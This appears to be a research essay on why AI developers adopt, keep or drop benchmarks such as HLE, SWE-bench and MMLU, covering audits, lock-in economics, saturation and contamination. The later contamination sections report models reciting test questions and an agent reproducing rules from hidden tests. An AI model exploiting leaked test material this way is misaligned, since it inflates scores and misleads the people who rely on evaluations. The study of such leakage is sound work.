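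A better comparison would use the share of announcements that mention HLE before and after the audit, because developers don't release models at a constant rate. Baack and colleagues have published their data, so others can calculate this share. Even then, a new benchmark's share might grow for reasons unrelated to the audit, so it would help to compare HLE with an equally new benchmark that nobody had criticised.

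Developers may also have had good reasons to keep using HLE. Chemistry makes up 7% of its questions, and biology and medicine together make up 11%. If 29% of the answers in these subjects were wrong, the errors would affect about 5% of the benchmark. Phan and colleagues later checked a similar group of questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. When the best models scored below 15%, as in the first HLE table, errors on this scale mattered little compared with the differences between models. They matter more as scores rise, because a stronger model gives more correct answers that a faulty key marks wrong. Other subjects may also contain errors, and mathematics alone accounts for 41% of the questions.

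The criticism led to cleaner versions. The Decoder reported that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted version of HLE in response to its own findings. In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba, including some from its Qwen team, published another checked version, HLE-Verified. Concerns about quality can therefore affect which benchmarks get made.

The original version is still in use, though. LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores, lists results under the plain name HLE from a technical report that the Qwen team itself published in September 2026. Developers who switch can no longer compare their models with scores on the original, so they may keep using it even if they think a newer version is better. Baack and colleagues' data end in 2025, so they cannot show how many developers have switched.

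### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI reacted very differently to flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Each task gives the model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code. The model must write a fix that passes a set of tests it is not shown.

SWE-bench Verified was a response to criticism of the original SWE-bench, released in 2023. Some of the original's tests rejected correct fixes, and some task descriptions left out necessary details. OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 of the tasks, three to each task, and published a verified set of 500 in August 2024. This set was the seventh most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' 2025 ranking, and the fourth most popular among closed models. Its popularity is evidence that developers value quality, but OpenAI's backing probably helped too.

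In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same, explaining the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. It found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

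One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the task description did not mention that name. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but gave the function another name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks that tested something other than programming ability.

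OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. In normal testing, GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included both the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

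Both problems concern validity, because a high score may reflect memory of a particular project and a low one may reflect unfair tests. But progress had also slowed. The best score had risen by just six points in six months, and OpenAI says this slowdown led it to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset. HLE, by contrast, still had plenty of room for higher scores when FutureHouse criticised it. This difference could mean that developers take validity more seriously once scores on a benchmark have little room to rise.

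The critics were also in different positions. FutureHouse was an outsider to HLE, while OpenAI had made SWE-bench Verified and could act on its own findings. OpenAI also competes with companies that reported scores on the benchmark, so it had a commercial interest in which tests the industry used. Its decision shows what one company did and the reasons it gave, but not how other developers responded.

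OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it soon had similar problems. The new benchmark had longer, more realistic tasks and showed fewer signs of leaked answers. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

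The replacement thus had a higher known share of faulty tasks than the benchmark it replaced, 30% against 16%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because in the earlier audit OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed and so would have missed tasks with tests weak enough to accept a bad fix. In the later audit, the engineers found such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%. The top model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have inferred requirements that the description left out, recalled the original solution, or benefited from weak tests. Some of the points on SWE-bench Pro are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can write correct software from the instructions it receives.

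The episode weakens the idea that developers ignore validity. OpenAI tried to choose a better benchmark, but the one it recommended turned out to have serious defects of its own, and OpenAI needed software agents and a team of engineers to find them. A developer with fewer resources might care just as much about validity and still rely on popularity.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would follow a group of benchmarks over time and estimate an equation such as

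$$\log(1 + U_i) = \alpha + \beta V_i + \gamma P_i + \delta A_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *U* is the number of times developers use benchmark *i* during some period, *V* is its validity at the start, *P* is its prominence at the start and *A* is its age. The last term covers everything else that affects use. If the third premise is true, β should be small, and if the second is true, γ should be positive, though observational data alone would not establish why.

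Researchers could compare validity with adoption by using Desai and colleagues' checks on 56 benchmarks as a rough measure of validity and counting uses in Baack and colleagues' dataset of company announcements. However, the two sets of benchmarks only partly overlap, and a single number would hide the different aspects of validity.

Errors in measuring validity would also make adopters seem to care less about validity than they do. If random error accounted for half of the variation in the validity scores, a simple regression on those scores would estimate β at about half its true size. Errors this large are plausible, because Bean and colleagues' reviewers agreed only moderately on much simpler questions about how researchers had built each benchmark.

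The timing of the measurements matters because prominence can damage validity. People discuss a popular benchmark and post its solutions online, where developers may collect them as training data. OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified describes this process. A study that measured validity after years of heavy use might find that the most popular benchmarks were the least valid, even if every developer had originally chosen the most valid one available.

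Researchers would also have to record what developers could reasonably have known when they chose a benchmark. A developer who used HLE in March 2025 had no audit to consult, but one who used it that September did. If developers responded to flaws only after an audit was published, β would be small for undisclosed flaws and larger for disclosed ones. A single estimate across both periods could not distinguish developers who did not know about a flaw from those who knew but did not care.

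## Why researchers reuse benchmarks that others use

A developer may know about a benchmark's flaws, care about them, and still run it because other people have published scores on it. This is a major difference from citing a paper, since more citations hardly make a paper more useful to the next author, though they may make it easier to find. If a benchmark has 500 published scores, a developer can run it once on a new model and compare the result with all of them.

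A benchmark's popularity is useful even to someone who knows exactly how good every benchmark is. In the music market and the study of Howard Hughes investigators, by contrast, popularity or fame was only a cue that people used to decide what to notice, or to guess at quality they couldn't easily judge. A participant who had listened carefully to all 48 songs would have had little use for the download counts.

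Scientific norms add to the advantage of standard benchmarks. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting about experiments on search and similar systems, includes a checklist that counts the unjustified use of non-standard benchmarks as a flaw. Researchers who use them have to explain why the standard ones would have been worse. The checklist also warns against using standard benchmarks in the wrong context, but researchers who choose unusual ones have more to justify.

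### Increasing returns and lock-in

Economists say that a technology has increasing returns to adoption if each new user makes it more valuable to the next. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models what happens when two such technologies compete. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, and keep what they choose. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B.

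In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert gives a numerical version. People who prefer technology A initially get a payoff of 10 from it and 8 from technology B, and the payoffs are reversed for people who prefer B. Each adoption of a technology raises its payoff by 0.1 for everyone. At first people follow their own preferences, so the gap in user numbers moves like the gap between heads and tails in repeated coin tosses. Once A leads by more than 20 users, its added payoff exceeds the 2-point preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on, which Arthur called lock-in.

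In this version, chance alone decides which technology wins. A lead of 21 takes an average of 21², or 441, choices to appear. If people's preferences differed by 1 instead of 2, a lead of 11 would be enough, and it would take an average of 121 choices to appear. Lock-in therefore comes much sooner when people see little difference between the options.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Puffert reproduces another example from Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, in which everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. Each person chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and each adoption makes A more attractive to the next person, so no one adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

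David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used similar reasoning to explain the standard keyboard. Typists learned touch typing on QWERTY machines, so employers bought those machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. David thought three conditions mattered: a typist's skills had to match the keyboard, a system became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily retrain. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change their keyboards cheaply.

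Published scores are tied to a benchmark, much as typists' skills are tied to a keyboard layout. Getting a model's score on another benchmark requires running the model again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

David compared the spread of QWERTY to an urn game much like Price's. The same mathematics can therefore describe both people who follow a crowd out of habit and people who benefit from joining it. Counts of how often researchers used each benchmark would not show which of these motives they had.

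### A choice between two benchmarks

Suppose benchmark A has validity worth 5 to a researcher and benchmark B has validity worth 8. A already has 40 published results, each worth another 0.1 for the comparison it allows, while B has none. Their total values are

$$V_A = 5 + 40 \times 0.1 = 9, \qquad V_B = 8 + 0 \times 0.1 = 8$$

The next researcher chooses A, which raises its value to 9.1 and gives the researcher after that a slightly stronger reason to choose it too. They all know that B is more valid and care about validity, but no one ever uses B. Someone who saw only their choices might conclude that they ignored validity.

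If the 40 earlier models also had results on B, B would be worth 12, and everyone would be better off using it. But no researcher gains by being the only one to switch. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* applies game theory to such cases. Staying with the old standard can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody does better by changing alone, and still be Pareto-inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would be better for some people and worse for none.

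An agreement among new researchers to use B wouldn't be enough, because the gain comes from moving the old results as well. If the next 20 researchers all chose B, the last would find 19 results on it and B would be worth 9.9 to them, whereas A would have been worth 10.9 to them if all 20 had stayed with it.

Somebody could do this by running older models on B. With 11 results, B would be worth 9.1, and the next researcher would choose it without any agreement. Each further use of A raises the number of results B needs by one. Whoever runs the older models does all the work, while everyone who uses B later benefits.

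The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that such traps last. As Puffert reports, they argued that people who foresee a better outcome have reason to coordinate, and that the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Benchmark creators do something similar when they test the leading models themselves before release, as Phan and colleagues did with HLE. OpenAI was trying to coordinate a move when it urged other developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified.

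Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee which option will turn out better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro before finding it faulty, which supports his point.

The example with benchmarks A and B probably makes lock-in look stronger than it is. Typists usually learned one keyboard, but a developer can run both benchmarks, and many run dozens. A popular benchmark therefore doesn't always displace a better one, although time and money limit how many a developer can run.

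Each new result may also add less to a benchmark's usefulness as results accumulate. Most developers want to compare a new model with a handful of leading rivals, so the 400th published score adds little. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if their returns stop rising, and the same may be true of benchmarks.

Scores also go out of date much faster than typing skills, because AI models change so quickly. If only 10 of A's 40 results are for models that anyone still cares about, A is worth 6 and the next researcher will choose B. A benchmark therefore has to keep attracting new results to remain useful for comparison.

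### Screening popular benchmarks for quality

In November 2026, *InfiX-V1* tried to balance comparability against quality when choosing tests for a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had further training as an assistant. It kept popularity as the main criterion, measured by how many of 24 reports on other base models included each of its 44 candidate tests.

They then measured how much each benchmark's scores fluctuated between versions of the same model saved near the end of training. They also checked whether the two halves of a benchmark gave consistent results, how many pairs of models it could separate, and how closely its ranking matched those of other benchmarks in the same domain. They kept the most often reported benchmarks, but only one from any group of near-duplicates. They replaced MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of short Python problems) with cleaner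 versions of the same tests.

The team dropped a benchmark for poor quality only if it was also rarely reported. It therefore kept the four benchmarks that fell below its minimum standard for quality, because they were popular.

The team compared its 23 benchmarks with 5,000 random selections from the same candidates and with a selection based on popularity alone. Each selection had the same number of benchmarks per domain.

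| Measure | Screened selection | Random selections: average (middle 90%) | Popularity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports per benchmark, out of 24 | 11.0 | 9.1 (7.7 to 10.5) | 12.7 |
| Model pairs separated | 74.6% | 71.8% (67.7% to 75.8%) | 71.9% |
| Consistency between halves | 0.883 | 0.866 (0.842 to 0.891) | 0.867 |
| Overlap with other benchmarks (lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.376 (0.337 to 0.417) | 0.409 |
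| Spread of models' average scores | 1.82 | 1.69 (1.42 to 1.95) | 1.56 |
| Agreement with the ranking from all candidates | 0.769 | 0.782 (0.615 to 0.923) | 0.667 |

The most popular benchmarks separated models almost exactly as well as random ones, and their halves were no more consistent with each other. Among these candidates, popularity did not indicate how precisely a benchmark measures. The popular selection did worse than the random average on the last three measures, partly because it kept all the near-duplicates, but its results were still within the range of the random selections, so choosing by popularity did no clear harm.

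Screening also helped only modestly. The screened selection beat the average random selection on every measure except agreement with the full ranking, but only its popularity was outside the range that chance would usually produce.

The comparison covers a narrow set of benchmarks. A typical one appeared in about nine of the 24 reports, so the results are weak evidence about obscure benchmarks. The quality measures also cover precision and overlap, not validity.

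The team relied less on other people's scores for its own results than its selection rule suggests, because it ran seven rival models itself on all 23 benchmarks with the same settings. A developer who has the resources to do this could compare open models just as well on an obscure benchmark. Popular benchmarks still help readers compare the new model with others that the developer didn't run.

### Repeated tuning on one test set

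Reuse also has a drawback, because developers adapt to a test they run repeatedly. If a team tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, it partly selects for luck. Suppose 1,000 versions each have a long-run accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. The best score among them would be about 81.3% on a test of 10,000 questions and about 89% on a test of 200. Real versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

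Many researchers feared that years of such tuning had made the scores on two popular image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, misleading. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt ImageNet's test set in the replication mentioned earlier, and did the same for CIFAR-10. They divided the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

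$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here *L* is the error rate, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the wider pools of images they represent. The first part is the effect of tuning on the old test set, the second is any difference in difficulty between the pools, and the third is sampling luck. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling luck could account for only about one point.

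Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to see whether scores fell because of tuning or because the new tests were harder. Newer models lost the least, although they had been through more rounds of tuning and should have lost the most if tuning were to blame. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7. AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the best model on the old test lost 10.7.

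The models' ranking barely changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and found that using only the easiest new images almost restored the original ImageNet scores.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, published the same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Competitors could see their scores on one part of the test data and adjust their models as often as they liked, but Kaggle chose the winner by scores on a hidden part. Kaggle usually divided the data at random, so the two parts should have been equally difficult.

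Roelofs and colleagues found little sign that tuning had inflated the visible scores. Even among the best entries, any effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. Most exceptions had very small test sets, or visible and hidden parts that were not random samples of the same data.

Both studies are reassuring about repeated tuning, but they come from a period when most researchers trained their models on data supplied with the benchmark. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, language models learn from huge collections of web pages, so evaluators don't know what test-related material a model has seen. A worse model may outrank a better one because it was trained on more of this material.

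### Test items in the training data

Contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data. Reuse makes this more likely because it puts more copies of a benchmark's questions and answers online.

Contamination can raise scores considerably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small Qwen language model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each benchmark. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. The leaked questions thus produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

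In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect with tighter controls. He created 2,048 groups of database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact linked to a code in the question, so a model could only guess unless it had learned that fact. For each type of task, he trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for half of the groups, and compared their accuracy on the same tasks.

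Learning the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, although the reworded versions relied on the same facts. Even with 64 training examples for each fact, the models got most of the tasks wrong. Knowing that a test item appeared in the training data is therefore not enough to tell how much this raised a score.

Contamination may still leave the ranking of models unchanged if it helps them all about equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. A model that had memorised the original questions should do worse on the reworded ones. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

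The method could detect serious contamination. When Xiao and Cheng added models deliberately trained on the GSM8K test questions, one fell ten places on the reworded version and another fell 17. In a simulation that gave half of the models an unfair advantage on half of the questions, the ranking didn't change much until the advantage reached about 16 percentage points. Among the public models, 95% of the estimated advantages were below 3.5 points.

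Rewording the questions would not reveal an advantage that persists when the wording changes, as the advantage in Singh's experiment did. Xiao and Cheng therefore repeated the comparison with newly written questions, and the correlation was still 0.972. Their results are fairly strong evidence about these 47 models, but the models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

Some newer models differ much more in their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested four recent base models on 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, often in order and with the correct answers. It even reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval, and none of this material was in its input.

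| Benchmark | Recited by ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Recited by DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA (main set) | 34.6% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% |

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. Contamination this uneven could change the order of a ranking, which Xiao and Cheng rarely saw happen.

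However, the adjustment is harsh, because a model may recite a question that it could also have solved. ERNIE didn't recite 19.9% of the GSM8K questions, and it got about 86% of those right, which gave it an adjusted score of 17.2%. It got about 92% of the recited questions right. On HumanEval, it recited all but six of the 164 problems and solved those six.

This doesn't rule out contamination, since the model may have seen the other questions in training without reproducing them. Its true rank among the four could be anywhere from first to last. But its HumanEval score is very weak evidence of programming ability, even if it could have solved every problem without having seen it in training.

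Popularity doesn't always lead to contamination that this method can detect. None of the four models recited a complete item from MATH-500 or HellaSwag, a widely used test of common sense.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also show signs of leakage. Following earlier work by Schaeffer and Räuker, Qin and colleagues examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In 9 of 63 tasks, the model wrote out a rule that appeared in the hidden tests but not in its instructions or in anything it had read while working. The earlier Kimi K3 did this in only one task. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a music task, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, though these appeared nowhere in the task.

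A fall in scores on modified tasks is weaker evidence. Qin and colleagues also ran K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have adapted too closely to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also have been harder, as the new ImageNet images were.

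The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Researchers need permission and computing power to train each model this way, and they can't compare the resulting scores directly with published ones. Rewording questions or penalizing recited items also makes scores hard to compare directly. A researcher who makes any of these corrections loses much of the advantage of using a popular benchmark.

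## How saturation limits a benchmark's lead

Developers keep running a popular benchmark because they can compare their results with many published scores. Those scores are of little use once all the best models do so well that their results are nearly the same. Papers don't have this problem, since a paper's citation total never falls, even if it attracts fewer new citations as it ages. If heavy use also helps models master a benchmark, saturation is a form of negative feedback, because a benchmark's prominence eventually helps to reduce that prominence.

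### A measure of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are that close together but well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark "stagnated". Their definition doesn't refer to human performance, because models can pass the human score and still differ from one another.

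Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise to be expected in their scores. For a score *s* on a test of *n* items, they estimate the standard error as

$$\text{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

With α at 1, this is the ordinary formula. Akhtar and colleagues set α at 0.5, so a test of 400 items counts as if it had only 20. The benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want size to dominate the results. The index *S* then depends on *R*, the ratio of the gap to the noise:

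$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\text{SE}(s_1)^2 + \text{SE}(s_5)^2}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

*S* is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them becomes larger than the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation moderate from 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on a test of 400 items and the fifth scores 0.90. With the default setting, the combined standard error is about 0.090, *R* is 0.22 and *S* is a very high 0.95. If all 400 items count fully, the standard error falls to 0.020, *R* rises to 0.99 and *S* drops to a moderate 0.38.

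Even with every item counted, the gap is only about one standard error, and a conventional test would require nearly two. But the formula is meant for models that answered different questions, and these two answered the same 400, with the better one getting eight more right. If it solved everything the other did plus those eight, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008). If it solved 28 questions that the other missed and missed 20 that the other solved, the difference could easily be luck. A leaderboard that publishes only total scores doesn't show which happened.

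The index also ignores the second condition in the definition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 on the same 400 items would give an index of 0.98, even higher than in the first example, because scores near the middle of the range are noisier. LiveBench, a test whose creators regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%. The index therefore measures whether the leading models score about the same, which can happen even if none of them has solved the test.

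Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including very high saturation in 14. These counts depend heavily on the default setting of α. Raising α to 1 left the benchmarks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band. This change lowers the index for any benchmark whose top models aren't tied, so it could only reduce the number that count as highly saturated.

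### Whether popularity wears benchmarks out

The simplest account of saturation is that popularity causes it. Developers tune their models to a popular test and its questions leak into training data, so it saturates sooner than an obscure one. Saturation would then count most against the leading benchmarks, much like the fatigue penalty in Cebrian and colleagues' simulation.

In Akhtar and colleagues' data, benchmarks with more citations had higher saturation indices, but they also tended to be older. After the team controlled for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The correlation with saturation was 0.13 for citation growth rate and 0.05 for the number of developers' reports that included the benchmark.

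The study was too small to rule out an effect of popularity. In a sample of about 60, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.27 to be significant, and the true correlation with citations could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to nearly 0.5. The result for developers' reports is more informative, because appearing in a report is closer to adoption than being cited is, but that correlation could still be as high as about 0.3.

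The study's choice of benchmarks may also have hidden an effect. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, so the study mostly compared popular benchmarks with very popular ones. It also required reasonably up-to-date leaderboards, which would exclude benchmarks that had saturated and fallen out of use. Six of the 60 benchmarks were MMLU and tests derived from it, so the sample provided less independent evidence than 60 unrelated benchmarks would.

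Akhtar and colleagues conclude that saturation comes more from cumulative exposure than from popularity itself. The evidence for an effect of age is modest. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age and test size had the most consistent associations with saturation in a model that combined all the traits. However, the index partly builds in the effect of size, because more items reduce noise.

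Age could also matter without any exposure, because as models improve they would do better even on a ten-year-old test that nobody had ever run. Hidden test questions could help separate exposure from general improvement, since models can't easily memorise them. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private.

The cause of saturation affects which benchmarks benefit from it. If popularity causes benchmarks to saturate, the leading benchmark loses its usefulness while less popular rivals keep theirs. If general progress is the cause, equally difficult rivals saturate at the same time, and only harder tests benefit.

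Zhu and colleagues measured headroom in a larger set of 158 benchmarks, mainly as the gap between a perfect score and the average reported score, with stronger models given more weight. Headroom had almost no correlation with the number of models whose reports included the benchmark (−0.03). Developers may prefer benchmarks with headroom, but heavy use may then reduce it, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Timing may also matter, because the averages include scores from as late as April 2026, while some developers had adopted the benchmarks in early 2025, when they were harder for the models of that time. The most reported benchmark, GPQA Diamond, appeared in the reports of 74 of the 117 models, and the average score of those 74 was about 84%.

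### How saturation differs from ageing

Ageing is the closest equivalent of saturation in citation models. In Wang, Song and Barabási's model, a paper's ability to attract citations fades smoothly with time since publication. Saturation depends instead on which AI models people want to compare, so two benchmarks released on the same day may saturate years apart. A benchmark can also be saturated for the best models but not for weaker ones.

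Saturation could overturn a large lead. Suppose the chance that a developer runs a benchmark is proportional to its past uses multiplied by 1 − *S*. An old benchmark with 400 uses and a saturation index of 0.95 has a weight of 20. A newer one with 40 uses and an index of 0.22 has a weight of about 31, so developers would choose it about 61% of the time, even though the old one has ten times as many uses. Without the saturation term, they would choose the newer one only 9% of the time.

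Something seems to prevent older benchmarks from keeping the advantage that linear preferential attachment without ageing would give them. Zhu and colleagues counted uses only by models released from 2025 onwards, so their totals roughly measure new uses. These totals had a correlation of just 0.02 with the benchmark's age, even though the sample excluded benchmarks with scores for fewer than three models, so the old benchmarks in it were ones that had survived. Early release mattered only among benchmarks less than six months old, where the correlation between age and use was 0.62, probably because developers need time to notice a test and run it.

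Scores can rise quickly. The best score on the full HLE was 8.0% in early 2025, and Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. *Watson & Holmes*, a February 2026 paper on a different reasoning test, gives the top score on HLE's public leaderboard as about 38%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score therefore rose about ninefold in 22 months, though the first and last figures are not strictly comparable because the models in the first tests had no tools.

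HLE is still not saturated under Akhtar and colleagues' definition. Anthropic lists three other models with scores of 67.7%, 65.6% and 57.2%. If the index uses the first and fourth of the four models' scores, it comes to about 0.04, lower than the 0.22 they calculated from earlier models. The benchmark therefore separates these models well, although three of the four come from one company and scores from a wider selection might be closer together.

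In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) use a simpler test, counting a benchmark as saturated if any model has scored at least 80%. Models had reached this mark on 27 of the 52 benchmarks they collected, all of which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and only two from earlier years. Deveci and Ataman say that models have reached 80% on nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but their figures imply at most 27 of 37, or 73%. The claim does hold for benchmarks released before 2024.

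Deveci and Ataman also observe that once a company's models do very well on a benchmark, the company tends to use that benchmark less or drop it for later models. They don't report how often this happened. It would help to measure how long developers keep using each benchmark. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) does this for researchers' use of language models, defining a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. The same definition would work for benchmarks, but it would measure how long people run a test, which may be longer than the test remains informative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that determining whether benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster requires dated score histories and a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, so it gives no estimate.

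### Why developers still run MMLU

The best models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, and many leading developers have since stopped reporting it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. When *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) discusses how its largest model compares with rivals on academic knowledge, it cites MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE instead of MMLU.

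Even so, 21 of the 117 models in Zhu and colleagues' data had MMLU scores, and technical reports from later in 2026 still include the test. Many of these scores are for small models or base models. MMLU separated a group of base models well in *Think Twice* (2026), an October report on the Metis-1.6 models, where their scores ranged from about 40% to 77%. AIME 2026 was far too hard for them, with 13 of the 16 entries in the same comparison at zero and the other three at 3.33%, or one problem out of 30.

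The choice of tests is also narrower for base models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that these models need benchmarks that don't require following instructions, and it uses MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MMLU may therefore be a good choice for testing base models, even though it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

Some of the remaining use comes from the need to compare new results with earlier ones. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model called Open-1B, used the same set of tests as an earlier report on the OLMo 2 family of models. It reproduced an MMLU score of 26.9% for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. MMLU was too hard to reveal much about models of this size, but leaving it out would have made the comparison with the earlier report incomplete.

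Some reports have dropped plain MMLU but kept other old tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) leaves it out when comparing a new base model with two earlier DeepSeek ones, but includes MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag from 2019, and GSM8K and HumanEval from 2021. Few other recent reports included HumanEval.

A saturated test can also have marketing value. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A weaker model can look nearly level with the best on such tests, which gives its developer a reason to report the scores. A leading developer has an incentive to omit them for the same reason, so a missing score doesn't prove that the developer considered the test saturated. The developer may also have skipped the test to save money.

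### Successors with familiar names

Replacements for a saturated benchmark often keep its name. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes two successors to MMLU. MMLU-Redux is a set of 3,000 MMLU questions whose answers people checked and corrected by hand. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 harder questions with up to ten options each, so guessing yields a score of about 10% instead of 25%. Another version, MMMLU, has MMLU's 14,042 questions in other languages. AIME gets a successor every year because the competition sets new problems.

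Zhu and colleagues' data show how widely developers used some of these tests. The table also includes the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), another source of competition problems. The average gives stronger models more weight, and the spread is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile scores.

| Benchmark | Models with scores | Average score | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 21 | 88% | 6 |
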